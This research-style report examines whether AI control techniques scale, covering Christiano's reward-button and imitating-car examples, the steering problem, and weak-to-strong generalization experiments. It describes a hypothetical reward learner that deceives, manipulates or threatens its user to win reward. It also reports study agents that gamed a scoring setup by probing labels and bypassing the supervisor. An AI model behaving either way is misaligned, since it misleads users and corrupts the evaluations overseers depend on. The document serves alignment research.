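# Extrapolating the scalability of AI control: which kinds of progress to assume and how to narrow disagreement

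## What it means for a control technique to scale

A control technique is any method for getting an AI system to do what its users want, to the best of its abilities. A technique is scalable if it keeps working, without new insights or fast-growing effort, as AI improves in a stated way. Nobody can test this directly, because the improved systems do not exist yet. Anyone who calls a technique scalable is therefore extrapolating from what they know of present systems. They assume that AI will improve in a particular way and infer how the technique would fare. A developer who picks a technique today with next year's systems in mind makes the same kind of inference, even if they never write it down.

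Modern AI systems get most of their behaviour from training, an automatic process that adjusts a program's internal numbers to improve its outputs by some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, a score that depends on what the system does. The system tries actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. The standard example is a program that learns to play a video game using the points on the screen as its reward. In imitation learning, the measure is resemblance to people. Engineers record what a person does in many situations, train a model to predict the person's next action, and have the system carry out whatever the model predicts. The system therefore copies the person's way of getting a result, whereas a reward specifies only the result and leaves the method open.

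Either kind of training can produce a system that is useful only because it is weak. The idea of scalability is meant to expose that dependence.

### The gap between our values and other values

The idea comes from Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, who set it out in a blog post preserved on Arbital as *Scalable AI control*. A Future of Life Institute survey of safety research dates the post to 2015. Christiano defined AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want them to do, as well as they can. More precisely, he wanted to minimize any gap between how well AI systems serve our values and how well they could serve some other set of values.

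A gap exists when engineers can direct a system's skill at some other objective but not at ours. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it is bad at everything shows no gap. Christiano expected that any gap would arise because some objectives are much easier to build into a machine than others. Researchers may become very good at making systems that pursue objectives defined directly by experience, as rewards are, or objectives with a short explicit formula. If human values are neither kind of objective, the best systems will optimise simple stand-ins for what people want, such as a shop's sales, which are easier to measure than whether customers are glad of what they bought.

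In 2015 Christiano saw no such gap in existing systems, so researchers faced the difficulty of experimenting on a problem that had not yet appeared. To get around this, he proposed looking for scalable techniques, which would keep working, and preferably work better, as systems grew more capable. Researchers could reject techniques that would eventually break or that needed constant invention to keep up. The Future of Life Institute survey cites the post for the warning that a "widening gap of potentially dangerous behavior" will appear if methods do not scale with intelligence. That wording is looser than the original, because Christiano's gap is one of comparative usefulness and can widen without anything dangerous happening.

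Comparing values in this way is difficult because ours may be harder to satisfy. Even a perfectly obedient machine would make faster progress towards a large heap of paperclips than towards a flourishing society. Christiano therefore suggests comparing performance on subgoals that many different values share. The Future of Life Institute survey gives the examples of information about the environment, safety from disruption, and extra computing power. An agent needs these for almost any goal, so the same measure applies whichever values it serves. If a system can guard a building very well when its own reward depends on it, but only passably when the owner asks, the difference is due to a failure of control, not the subtlety of the owner's values. Christiano thought that closing the gap on shared subgoals alone would be good news, since most catastrophic scenarios involve AI systems that fail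 to pursue these subgoals on people's behalf.

Christiano (2017), in the January slides *Scalable AI control*, frames the comparison as an engineering problem. The task is to take a "benchmark" AI, meaning whatever system works best, and build an aligned counterpart from the same ingredients. The counterpart should be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and remain so as the ingredients improve. Each possible benchmark sets a different problem, so a solution for one kind of AI may not work for another.

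The word "control" now usually means limiting the harm that a misaligned system can do. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes it as the mechanisms, such as monitoring or a kill switch, that restrain a system which acts against human interests. Christiano (2016), in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, still used the word for the problem of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called nearly the same problem "agent alignment", which it described as creating agents that behave as the user intends. From here on, this report uses "control" in the older sense.

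### The reward button

Christiano's first example of a technique that does not scale is giving the user of a reinforcement learner a button that delivers reward. The user asks for something, watches what the learner does, and presses the button if the result is good. With luck, the learner comes to interpret requests correctly and satisfy them. Christiano called this a fine approach for the systems of the time, though he added that they were not yet smart enough to make it worthwhile.

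Suppose the learner improves until it is a world-class party planner, but the button stays the same. The first problem is the user's judgment. The button rewards plans that look good to the user, which are not quite the same as plans that would make a good party. The difference hardly mattered while the learner was mediocre, because a plan that looked good to the user was about the best available. Once the learner knows more about parties than the user does, training pushes it towards plans that look good to the user, even when other plans would make a better party.

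Giving people more time to judge a decision helps up to a point. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, illustrates this with chess. An amateur who looks at a stronger player's move for a few minutes will not learn whether it was good, but in a few hours she could work through the alternatives and form a real opinion. If she plays a machine far above her level, she may criticise a move and realise only later that it was right. The profile also describes a phone that interrupts its owner during a call. If the phone is much better than the owner at predicting the consequences of the interruption, the owner's annoyance, though honest, is a poor guide to whether the phone should have rung.

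The other problem is the button itself. The learner gets its reward whenever the user presses the button, whether or not the user is satisfied. It can get the user to press it by doing the task, but also by deceiving, manipulating or even threatening them. A learner with little ability can't deceive, manipulate or threaten anyone. A learner that is better at finding ways to get reward will find these too, and some may be quicker than doing the task.

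This is a *control* failure, in Christiano's sense, because the same learner could do better for itself than it does for the user. It would use all its ability to protect its physical security, which keeps the rewards coming. If its income depended on planning parties, it would use its full skill to throw the most profitable party it could, but the user gets a party that looks nice. The learner's ability is the same in each case, and the gap between the results grows as that ability grows.

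This is an argument, not experimental evidence, and some parts of it are easier to doubt than others. The part about deception and threats assumes that training leads a capable learner to pursue the reward signal itself, which a sceptic may doubt. The part about judgment assumes much less. A learner that does not pursue the reward signal could still end up making plans that merely look good, because training reinforced such plans.

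### A car that drives like a person

The second example fails less obviously. Developers teach a car to drive by recording its sensor readings and actions while an expert drives it, then training a model to predict the expert's actions from the readings. The car then does whatever the model predicts the expert would do. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that this produces decent driving, but notes that in reality the procedure has some rather serious problems.

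However good the learning becomes, a car that copies human drivers will never drive much better than they do. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, even when they expect the car ahead to brake, and a more accurate model of their behaviour will, if anything, reproduce that delay more exactly. At thirty metres a second, the car travels nine metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds. The delay is unnecessary, since the car's sensors register the lights at once.

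The imitating car counts as a failure, even though it deceives nobody and is no more dangerous than the person it copies, because the same learning system could be used in a way that improves further. Engineers could specify the goals of driving (don't crash, keep the ride smooth, arrive soon) and let the system work out how to meet them. As AI improves, that car pulls ahead of the imitator, and anyone who insists on imitation gives up more and more performance. According to Christiano's slides, if the aligned version lags behind, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. Society then faces a legal and political problem, which is easier to solve the smaller researchers have made the lag.

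Using reward instead of imitation also brings back the problem of the reward button. Somebody has to write down a reward such as "don't crash, ride smoothly, arrive soon", and a strong enough optimiser will exploit whatever the author left out. Imitation avoids this danger by giving up superhuman performance. A technique that scaled would have to avoid the danger and keep the performance, which helps to explain why there are so few candidates.

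### The four parts of a complete claim

A claim that a control technique scales needs to specify the technique, the kind of AI progress it must cope with, a measure of success, and how much work people may do to keep the technique going. Christiano insisted that such a claim is meaningful only relative to a particular kind of progress, because AI does not advance steadily along a single spectrum of capability. Faster computers and better optimisation are different kinds of progress, and a technique may cope with either one and fail with the other. His remarks about shared subgoals supply the measure of success, and he also raised the question of ongoing human work.

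The allowance for extra work is the part people most often leave vague. Very few algorithms carry over to a radically different setting without modification, so requiring no extra work would rule out nearly everything. Arbital's text gives two examples of acceptable extra work: a technique could make future systems 1% harder to deploy, or take a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. Christiano would not accept a technique that relies on insights nobody has yet had, on an unknown and possibly large amount of labour, or on labour that is large compared with all of AI research.

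A 1% overhead differs from a missing insight in predictability more than in size. A company can budget for the overhead, but nobody knows how much work the insight will take or whether anyone will have it in time. The claim "We will improve the reward when the need arises" may turn out to be true, but it is a forecast about future researchers and gives very little information about the technique in use today.

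For the reward button, the four parts could read as follows.

1. Technique: a user presses a button to reward a reinforcement learner after each task done well.
2. Kind of progress: learners get steadily better at maximising whatever reward they receive, while nobody improves the way of giving it.
3. Measure of success: how well the learner secures things like safety and resources for the user, compared with how well it secures them when its own reward depends on them.
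4. Extra work allowed: about 1% on top of the ordinary effort of deployment, with no new ideas about reward.

In this form the claim is precise enough that it could be false, and Christiano's argument gives reasons why it might be. If the progress covers only tasks whose results the user can fully check, and the learner can influence the user only through those results, both objections lose most of their force and the claim may well be true. If the fourth part instead allows any insight that future researchers happen to have, the claim is nearly empty, because an unlimited supply of future insights would make any technique scale.

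Changing the first part makes a new claim rather than defending the old one. Kumar reports that Christiano himself suggested an approach for when users can no longer judge an AI system's decisions. A less capable system would evaluate the decisions of a more capable one, with people overseeing the process, and the more capable system would then be used to train a still more capable successor. This may be a better technique, but it needs its own four parts and its own argument. Christiano was already worried that such machines might stray from human values as they surpassed human intelligence.

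Much disagreement about whether a method "works" probably comes from people filling in these parts differently. If one person assumes next year's model and a team of engineers who patch problems as they turn up, and another assumes a far stronger optimiser and no patches, they can reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

### The stricter version of 2017

On 6 February 2017 Christiano restated what he wanted from an alignment method as three requirements: security, competitiveness and scalability. A secure method works even in the least convenient world, where circumstances behave like an adversary. The system may still make mistakes, but it never responds to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they keep physical control of the hardware and the training. A competitive method gives systems as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means.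 Christiano pointed out that one can easily avoid an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much one has to sacrifice. A scalable method works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

The new list separates things that the 2015 post combined. In these terms, the reward button fails to scale, and a button that rewards deception is hardly secure either. The imitating car looks more like a failure of competitiveness, since its driving stays the same while other cars improve.

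The allowance for extra work also became stricter. Christiano would now count a strategy as a success if the additional resources it needs grow sublinearly, so that the share used for alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. If a project uses total resources $R$, of which $A(R)$ go to alignment, the condition is that $A(R)/R \to 0$ as $R$ grows. A strategy with $A(R) = \sqrt{R}$ meets this condition, since alignment would use 100 units of a 10,000-unit project (1%) and 1,000 units of a 1,000,000-unit project (0.1%). A flat overhead of 1% does not meet it, because the share never falls, although Christiano had said in 2015 that such an overhead would seem great. The difference has little practical importance when the flat overhead is 1%, but would matter a great deal if it were 30%.

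Christiano's main reason for setting such a high standard is that people are too optimistic about when a non-scalable scheme will break down. When the future is unclear, anyone can decide that things will probably be all right for a few more generations, and there is no evidence to prove them wrong. It is much harder to fool oneself about whether a scheme has a breaking point at all. Similarly, he argues that one can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but if it isn't, it is very hard to say how far behind it will fall.

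He also thought that AI research might become largely automated, in which case capabilities could change too quickly for researchers to keep up by patching their methods as they go. He argued that anyone who expects more computing power to make the problem easy should be able to solve it now, or at least explain how it would become easy. An explanation that is precise enough is already a scalable proposal.

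Christiano planned to aim for a method sufficient for a good outcome, and to weaken the requirements only if he found a fundamental obstacle. When the requirements circulated among other researchers, they drew the objection that a requirement can be impossible to meet without the obstacle being visible. Researchers might spend years trying to guarantee that a system is robust and never succeed or learn why they couldn't, while ordinary systems turned out to be robust enough to avoid catastrophic failure. Their work would then have been wasted. Christiano had partly anticipated this objection. He held that it is very hard to say in advance what is possible, that he had not yet seen a fundamental obstacle, and that if there was one, understanding it would be valuable in itself. This reply depends on thinking about the problem being likely to reveal the obstacle, and the objector had little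 confidence that it would.

The objection is stronger against strictness as a research plan than against strictness as a way of reading claims. Somebody may reasonably deploy a technique that they expect to fail eventually, provided they have said when they expect it to fail and what they will do before then. They then have to defend that date, and Christiano thought people make this kind of judgment badly.

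## Arguing from systems that exist instead of imagined abilities

Anyone predicting when a control technique will fail needs some description of the stronger system it will be used on. They can imagine a future system's abilities and work out what people could do with them, or they can imagine an existing system improving. Christiano tried the first approach before recommending the second.

### The steering problem

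Arbital's *The steering problem*, which Christiano wrote before his post on scalability, uses the first approach. Christiano assumes that researchers have machines with human-level cognitive abilities and can use them as black boxes, giving them inputs and reading the outputs without looking inside. He asks whether the researchers can write a program that is as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities.

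Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. Its owners could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too complex and varied. They could build an AI that imitates successful organisers, but it would have the same limit as the imitating car. Or they could tell the AI to maximise their satisfaction with the conference. Evaluating the conference thoroughly would take far more resources, but if they evaluated it superficially, they would get a conference that does well on superficial measures. A person who cares about the conference needs none of this, and the steering problem is to write a program that could take that person's place.

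One could also keep people in charge and use AI only as an assistant. Christiano thought this appropriate while AI remained limited, but expected it to become too expensive, too slow, or too hard for the people involved. He imagined a million humans overseeing a billion machines, engineers checking individual Google searches, and a physics undergraduate supervising a team of world-class physicists.

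To make the question definite, he picks a particular human, Hugh, and defines each black box by comparison with him.

- A question-answerer receives a statement and outputs a probability. It is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's.
- A function learner sees a series of labelled examples and guesses the label of the next one. It is Hugh-level if, after any series, its guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's.
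- A reinforcement learner is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of observations, its expected performance from then on is as good as Hugh's.

Hugh has a reasonably powerful computer in all these comparisons, so he can turn raw camera data into a picture before judging it. Christiano also considers a box that can run any algorithm in a single step. This box is, in a sense, Hugh-level at every task that anyone can state precisely, but it isn't clear how to use it to solve the steering problem. Nobody can say exactly what "be as useful as possible" means, and more computing power doesn't provide that definition.

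Christiano defines usefulness by substitution. Let H be a box that simulates Hugh, or consults him remotely, as quickly as the other boxes run. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a purpose X if people can efficiently convert any project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P instead. The new project must not take much longer, need much more computing power or human labour, or have significant extra side effects. If H can choose the conference speakers unsupervised, a program that needs ten people to check its choices is not as useful as Hugh for that purpose.

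"Well-motivated" can mean motivated to help the user's project succeed. Christiano also offers a version that doesn't require judging anyone's motives. In this version, the program should be as useful as any given human when it runs on boxes with that human's abilities, so better boxes should give a better program. Above human level there is no Hugh to compare with, so Christiano instead asks for a system nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same abilities.

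### Why Christiano turned to existing systems

Christiano still recommended the steering problem when he wrote about scalability, but he criticized it for lacking precision and for relying on well-defined boxes that may not match the abilities people actually develop.

The term "human-level abilities" is imprecise. It might mean human performance on high-level tasks, or the perception, intuition and motor control that the brain provides. Christiano thought the problem was harder in the second case, because a system made of human-like parts might pursue its own agenda, as a human might. The definition of usefulness is exact for a single purpose X, but he extends it only informally to "the tasks we care most about".

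In the original text, he had already considered the mismatch between boxes and real abilities. He accepted that many solutions would not apply and that all would be incomplete. But he thought it a larger leap to say that ideas for clean, reliable components would be irrelevant to messy ones, and he suggested that researchers could gradually make the boxes more realistic by assuming weaker guarantees about them. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help anyone decide which solutions will still apply to real abilities.

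His own progress report, Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, illustrates the trouble, because the outlook depended on which kind of system he assumed, and nobody knew which kind AI research would produce. Given a human-level question-answerer, he thought he had a reasonable candidate solution, but it was hard to test, relied on people behaving sensibly in very unusual situations, and was hard to adapt to more realistic capabilities. Given a predictor, he had a solution that people could test thoroughly, but the predictor had to be very powerful. Given a reinforcement learner, he had a superficially plausible solution but little idea whether it would work.

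With an existing system, researchers don't have to guess what the box will be like. They have what Christiano calls an "extremely precise and internally detailed model system", and can run it to see what it does. The difficulties return when they ask what kinds of progress a technique should cope with, since the improved systems are as imaginary as Hugh's boxes. Christiano's claim is that the difficulties return in a milder form, more closely tied to actual AI progress, which makes it easier for people to agree on which extrapolations are reasonable. (His sentence literally describes the difficulties as "much less precise", apparently a slip, since his point is that the discussion has become *more* precise.)

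The reasoning behind this claim is probably that anyone who argues from an imagined ability has to defend the whole description of it, including that it will exist and that it will have some guarantees but not others. Someone who starts from a real system only has to defend a change to it, such as running the same learner on faster computers. People have seen changes of that kind before, so they have some idea of what those changes do and don't do.

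### What real systems settle and what they leave open

Starting from real systems also allows early checks. If somebody claims that a technique will work on next year's model, people can test that claim when the model arrives, but they may never be able to test a claim about Hugh-level boxes this way.

However, people agree less about existing systems than this suggests. According to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the AI company's alignment researchers, experts disagree widely about the trajectory of AI and even about what current systems can do. Models quickly reach the top of many benchmarks, including difficult ones, and the scores then can't be used to extrapolate progress. Meanwhile, the practical impact of AI often lags behind what high scores suggest. People who can run a model may still not know what it can do.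 Even so, experiments can settle most disputes about a current model, and I would rather have those disputes than one about what "Hugh-level" means, which experiments can't settle.

A deeper difficulty is that people can accept all the facts and still disagree about what they are evidence for. Suppose a reinforcement learner with a reward button has never tricked its user. One person takes this as evidence that the training gives learners good intentions, and another thinks the learner isn't yet good enough at trickery to benefit from it. Every honest success so far fits both views, and we can't tell which is right until the learner is able to trick people, which is late to find out.

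Christiano's starting point was a case of this kind, since he saw no gap in the systems of 2015 and had to argue that one could appear. Imagined boxes have an advantage here because a theorist can stipulate that a box can deceive its user and work out what follows before any such machine exists. So his claim seems right about improvements in abilities that systems already have to some degree, but much weaker about abilities that no system has yet.

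### Other ways to choose problems

Christiano compared scalability with several other goals for research, one of which is to pursue a long-term vision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of aligning advanced AI, derived its research problems from a particular vision of how sophisticated AI might serve human interests. Christiano worried that so much depended on this vision. Most of the researchers he knew who objected to MIRI's agenda found the vision implausible, and there were no good rules for settling the argument. Even spectacular success with the agenda would not have reassured them. He reasoned that if the choice of vision matters so much, most of the effort should go into making that choice, which counts against organising research around pursuing one vision. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, because pursuing a vision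 also tests it.

He thought working on subproblems was much the same. A researcher might expect value learning, in which a machine works out what people want, to matter much more in future systems. Machines are bad at it today, so researchers already have concrete work to do. But choosing this subproblem again depends on a belief about what a successful approach will eventually need.

Hard cases require far fewer assumptions about future AI because they already exist. Researchers can look for domains where machines outperform people and people can't easily judge the result, and try to get very good control there. But these problems cover a narrow range of conditions and only a few of the possible failures, and the stakes are small enough that ad hoc fixes can deal with most of them. The case for caring about them probably still needs some argument about the future. Christiano considered hard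 cases a useful complement to scalability, as long as researchers could trace failures of scalability back to failures of existing systems.

The remaining alternative is to construct a present-day problem that resembles the future one but is already difficult. Christiano describes a game between two AI systems, a reinforcement learner with some hard-to-communicate information about what it wants and an assistant with far more computing power. Researchers may design the assistant however they like, but they have to find a design, and a strategy for the learner, that let the learner achieve its goals nearly as well as if it had the assistant's resources itself. The learner stands for the human, so researchers can study a powerful assistant without waiting for one that is more capable than people.

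Christiano thought this might be more promising than scalability, but that there was a good chance its difficulties would prove fatal. A solution can work in the game and be useless in reality. For instance, the learner could pass its reward signals to the assistant, but humans have no reward signal to pass on. Some difficulties may depend on how capable the assistant is in absolute terms, and a large gap between two weak machines won't reveal them. The game also adds difficulties unrelated to control, such as building a learner that is a good model of a human.

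### A weak model in the human's place

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published an analogy of this sort, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which a small language model supervised a much larger one. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text. A shorter stage called fine-tuning then adapts them to a task. The experiment had three steps.

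1. The team fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to some task and recorded its score, the weak performance. They then had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those flawed labels, and scored it against the correct answers. This score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They fine-tuned the large model on correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do with good supervision. This score is the strong ceiling.

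The student could simply learn to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a large pretrained model should already have a good internal representation of many tasks. The supervisor then doesn't need to teach it a new skill, only to indicate which of its existing skills to use. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

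If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that falls to 54% gets −0.2. The ratio doesn't show the size of the gap, since scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5. Calculating it also requires knowing the correct answers, so nobody could do it in the situation the experiment represents, where the task is beyond human judgment.

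The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The team tested them on 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics and common sense, as well as on chess puzzles and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts.

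| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 0.4 across small gaps | PGR falls | Going through models of intermediate size |
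| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low | Training the student on the dialogues first, without the preferences |

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence method raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. When the student was small, the method did slightly worse than plain training. Going through intermediate models helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all with reward modelling. In reward modelling, training on the dialogues beforehand raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. None of the methods worked in every setting, and the team presented them as proofs of concept.

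Anyone extrapolating from this experiment has to choose which row of the table to use. The language datasets suggest that weak supervision will recover more of the gap as models grow, and the chess puzzles suggest the reverse. The reward-modelling result is perhaps the most relevant to developers, because reward models of this kind were used to train ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to maximise predicted approval. Burns and colleagues concluded that this method will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work.

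The details of training also make extrapolation harder. The student's objective is to match the weak labels, including their mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that met this objective perfectly would copy its supervisor and have a PGR of 0. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall within the first pass through the data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. So the technique works partly because the student does not fully achieve its objective, and better optimisation is one of the kinds of progress under which Christiano wanted techniques to keep working.

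Another result suggests less trouble, because larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Pretrained models may have difficulty reproducing the errors of smaller models, at least from limited data. It is unclear whether they would have as much difficulty reproducing human errors.

### Where the analogy may mislead

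Burns and colleagues listed "imitation saliency" as one of two important disanalogies between their experiment and human supervision of future models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they will have learned from so much human writing. A student model supervised by humans might therefore learn to output what its supervisor would say instead of its own better judgment. The experiment captures this danger only in part, because nobody had pretrained its student models to imitate small language models.

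They called the other disanalogy "pretraining leakage". The students had probably seen many of the tasks in some form before the experiment began. Simple science questions, for example, are all over the internet, along with good human answers. A superhuman model may acquire its most important abilities without ever seeing them demonstrated, and such abilities could be harder to bring out. As a small test of this, the team had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a vision model trained on unlabeled images. The student did much better than AlexNet. This suggests that weak supervision can bring out some abilities that nobody demonstrated, though classifying images is very different from judging whether a million lines of code are safe.

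Both disanalogies would make today's results look too good. Christiano had predicted this kind of trouble with analogies, where a solution works on the stand-in but fails on the real problem. The team proposed some ways to test how much the disanalogies matter. Researchers could have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models and see whether the results are similar. They could also take a reward model that had learned from weak labels, train another system hard against it, and see whether it still gives sensible scores. The 2023 experiments measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not include that second stage of training.

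### What later work found

Some follow-up work made the supervisor's job more realistic. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, pointed out that people will have to judge material that is unfamiliar as well as difficult, as a radiologist does when reading scans from a new machine. They trained weak supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

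To address this, they used several weak supervisors at once. The student first learned from the examples on which all the supervisors agreed, then adjusted each supervisor's weight as training continued. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it never saw the correct answers. The method beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data. However, it needs at least one supervisor that does reasonably well on the new material, which may not exist for superhuman work.

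Theory points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to generalise well and be well calibrated (its confidence must match its accuracy), and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

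*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on pretraining. The students were copies of two language models saved at successive points in pretraining, 154 from one model and 317 from the other. Smaller models from the same families supervised them on judging helpfulness and harmlessness. The earliest copies failed to surpass their supervisors. Later copies did steadily better, before performance levelled off and fluctuated. A student did better when a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal activity, which fits the idea that weak labels bring out a concept the student already has.

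Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical model of why the improvement stops. In simplified form, their bound on the student's expected squared distance from the truth is

$$c\,D_0 + (1-c)\left(\text{training noise} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

Here $D_0$ is the largest squared distance at which the student can start and still count as well pretrained, $\phi$ limits how far the supervisor's systematic errors can distort training, and $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. The weight $c$ shrinks as training continues, which removes the starting error from the bound but leaves the supervisor's contribution. Doubling $\phi$ quadruples that contribution. This is an upper bound in a simplified model, so a real student may do better.

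These results confirm that weak-to-strong generalisation in language models depends heavily on pretraining, but they don't show how much of that generalisation is leakage. Students would improve during pretraining whether it helps by building general concepts or by exposing them to many examples of people judging what is helpful and harmless. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which the student learns the target task from weak labels while retaining what it learned about other tasks. The student in that account surpasses its supervisor by knowing more than one task, which is a weaker achievement than beating the supervisor at the supervisor's own task.

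*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, provides the clearest test of whether a method carries over to a larger system. Anthropic summarised the study in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task, using a pair of small open models, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

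That figure needs caution because the agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, so the test data guided their search as well as measuring its success. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but none of them had predicted these tricks. A high PGR doesn't guarantee that the student learned anything from its supervisor.

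The best method nevertheless scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding when the researchers later applied it to those tasks. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to test one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but here the improvement was only half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

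Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to extract a good enough signal from the larger model, and that the method has no fundamental flaw. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models, so a method that did well on a small model by exploiting its features could fail on a larger one. One trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The trial used the base model's immediate choice between two answers, and the researchers had not yet tried letting the model reason first.

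## Choosing which kinds of progress to assume

Predicting whether a control technique will still work on next year's AI requires assuming which capabilities will improve, not just that the AI will be "more capable". A model can improve much more at one thing than another, and the technique may depend on only one of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives an example from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the group's index of overall capability with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Judging whether people can still check a model's code requires the software engineering score, which the overall index doesn't show.

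A single capability score is still useful. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that benchmark scores correlate well, even across domains, so a model with a higher overall score will usually be better at most tasks. But the reward button fails when the learner knows more about parties than its user does, or when the learner becomes good at manipulating the user. A score built from mathematics and coding problems doesn't directly measure knowledge of parties or skill at manipulation, so anyone who claims scalability has to say which kind of progress the claim covers.

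### Foreseeable progress

Christiano wanted techniques that could handle simple, foreseeable kinds of progress, and gave three easy examples: faster computers, better optimisation strategies, and richer model classes that are easier to optimise over. A model class is the set of programs that training can choose from. Faster computers let the same training run for longer or on a larger model. Better optimisation finds a higher-scoring program in the same set, and a richer class adds programs to the set. All three raise the reward a system can earn without changing what the reward is for, so they expose any technique that works only because the system is bad at earning reward.

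Christiano suggested three ways to widen the list. Researchers can include progress on techniques that already exist but are impractical, consider particular future capabilities, or try to design control techniques for completely unanticipated developments, making fewer and fewer assumptions about what those developments will be. Each step covers more futures but gives researchers less to reason from. Particular future capabilities bring back the problem with Hugh's imaginary boxes, and someone who assumes almost nothing about a development can't say much about how it will affect a reward model. Christiano thought the concrete, foreseeable cases were already hard enough.

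The short list rests on the idea that AI might become very powerful by improving in ways people already recognise. In November 2016 Christiano called this possibility "prosaic" AI, meaning systems that can replicate human behaviour without anyone having had a qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He gave it a modest probability, more than 10%, but argued that it deserved the largest share of alignment research. Researchers could start at once because they already had the basic learning methods, and any more exotic AI would probably use many of the same methods.

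He also argued that missing details matter less than one might expect. Suppose several designs might win, the most likely has a 25% chance, and each needs a completely different control technique. Researchers who work only on the most likely design will find their work useful a quarter of the time, so knowing the winner in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, knowing the winner multiplies productivity by at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely design. Researchers do lose productivity by starting before they know the winner, but the loss doesn't justify waiting.

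Some researchers, especially at MIRI, objected that nobody could align prosaic AI without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano doubted that anyone could be confident of this. He thought that if it was true, people needed to know, because they would then have to rely on agreements between developers to prevent a catastrophe.

The assumption has held up so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in the group's newsletter, finds that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a language model released almost six years later, don't look very different as algorithms. Someone who assumed in 2016 that progress would need a new theory of intelligence would have prepared for the wrong systems.

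### Predictions and working assumptions

In his post on scalability, Christiano assumed that reinforcement learning, broadly construed, would remain a dominant method and that there would be no progress in reward engineering, the work of designing rewards that reflect what people want. He called the first assumption plausible though unlikely and the second implausible. He guessed that doing nothing about control would be enough, because he expected people to be good at building AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI that does anything.

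Researchers can have good reason to organise their work around an assumption they believe to be false. Christiano illustrates this with an engineer at a car company who is thinking of safety features for the 2018 model. She could tell herself that no more work is needed, because the 2018 car will obviously have every reasonable safety precaution. But the car will have them only if somebody thinks of them, which is her job, so she imagines the car without them to find out what it needs.

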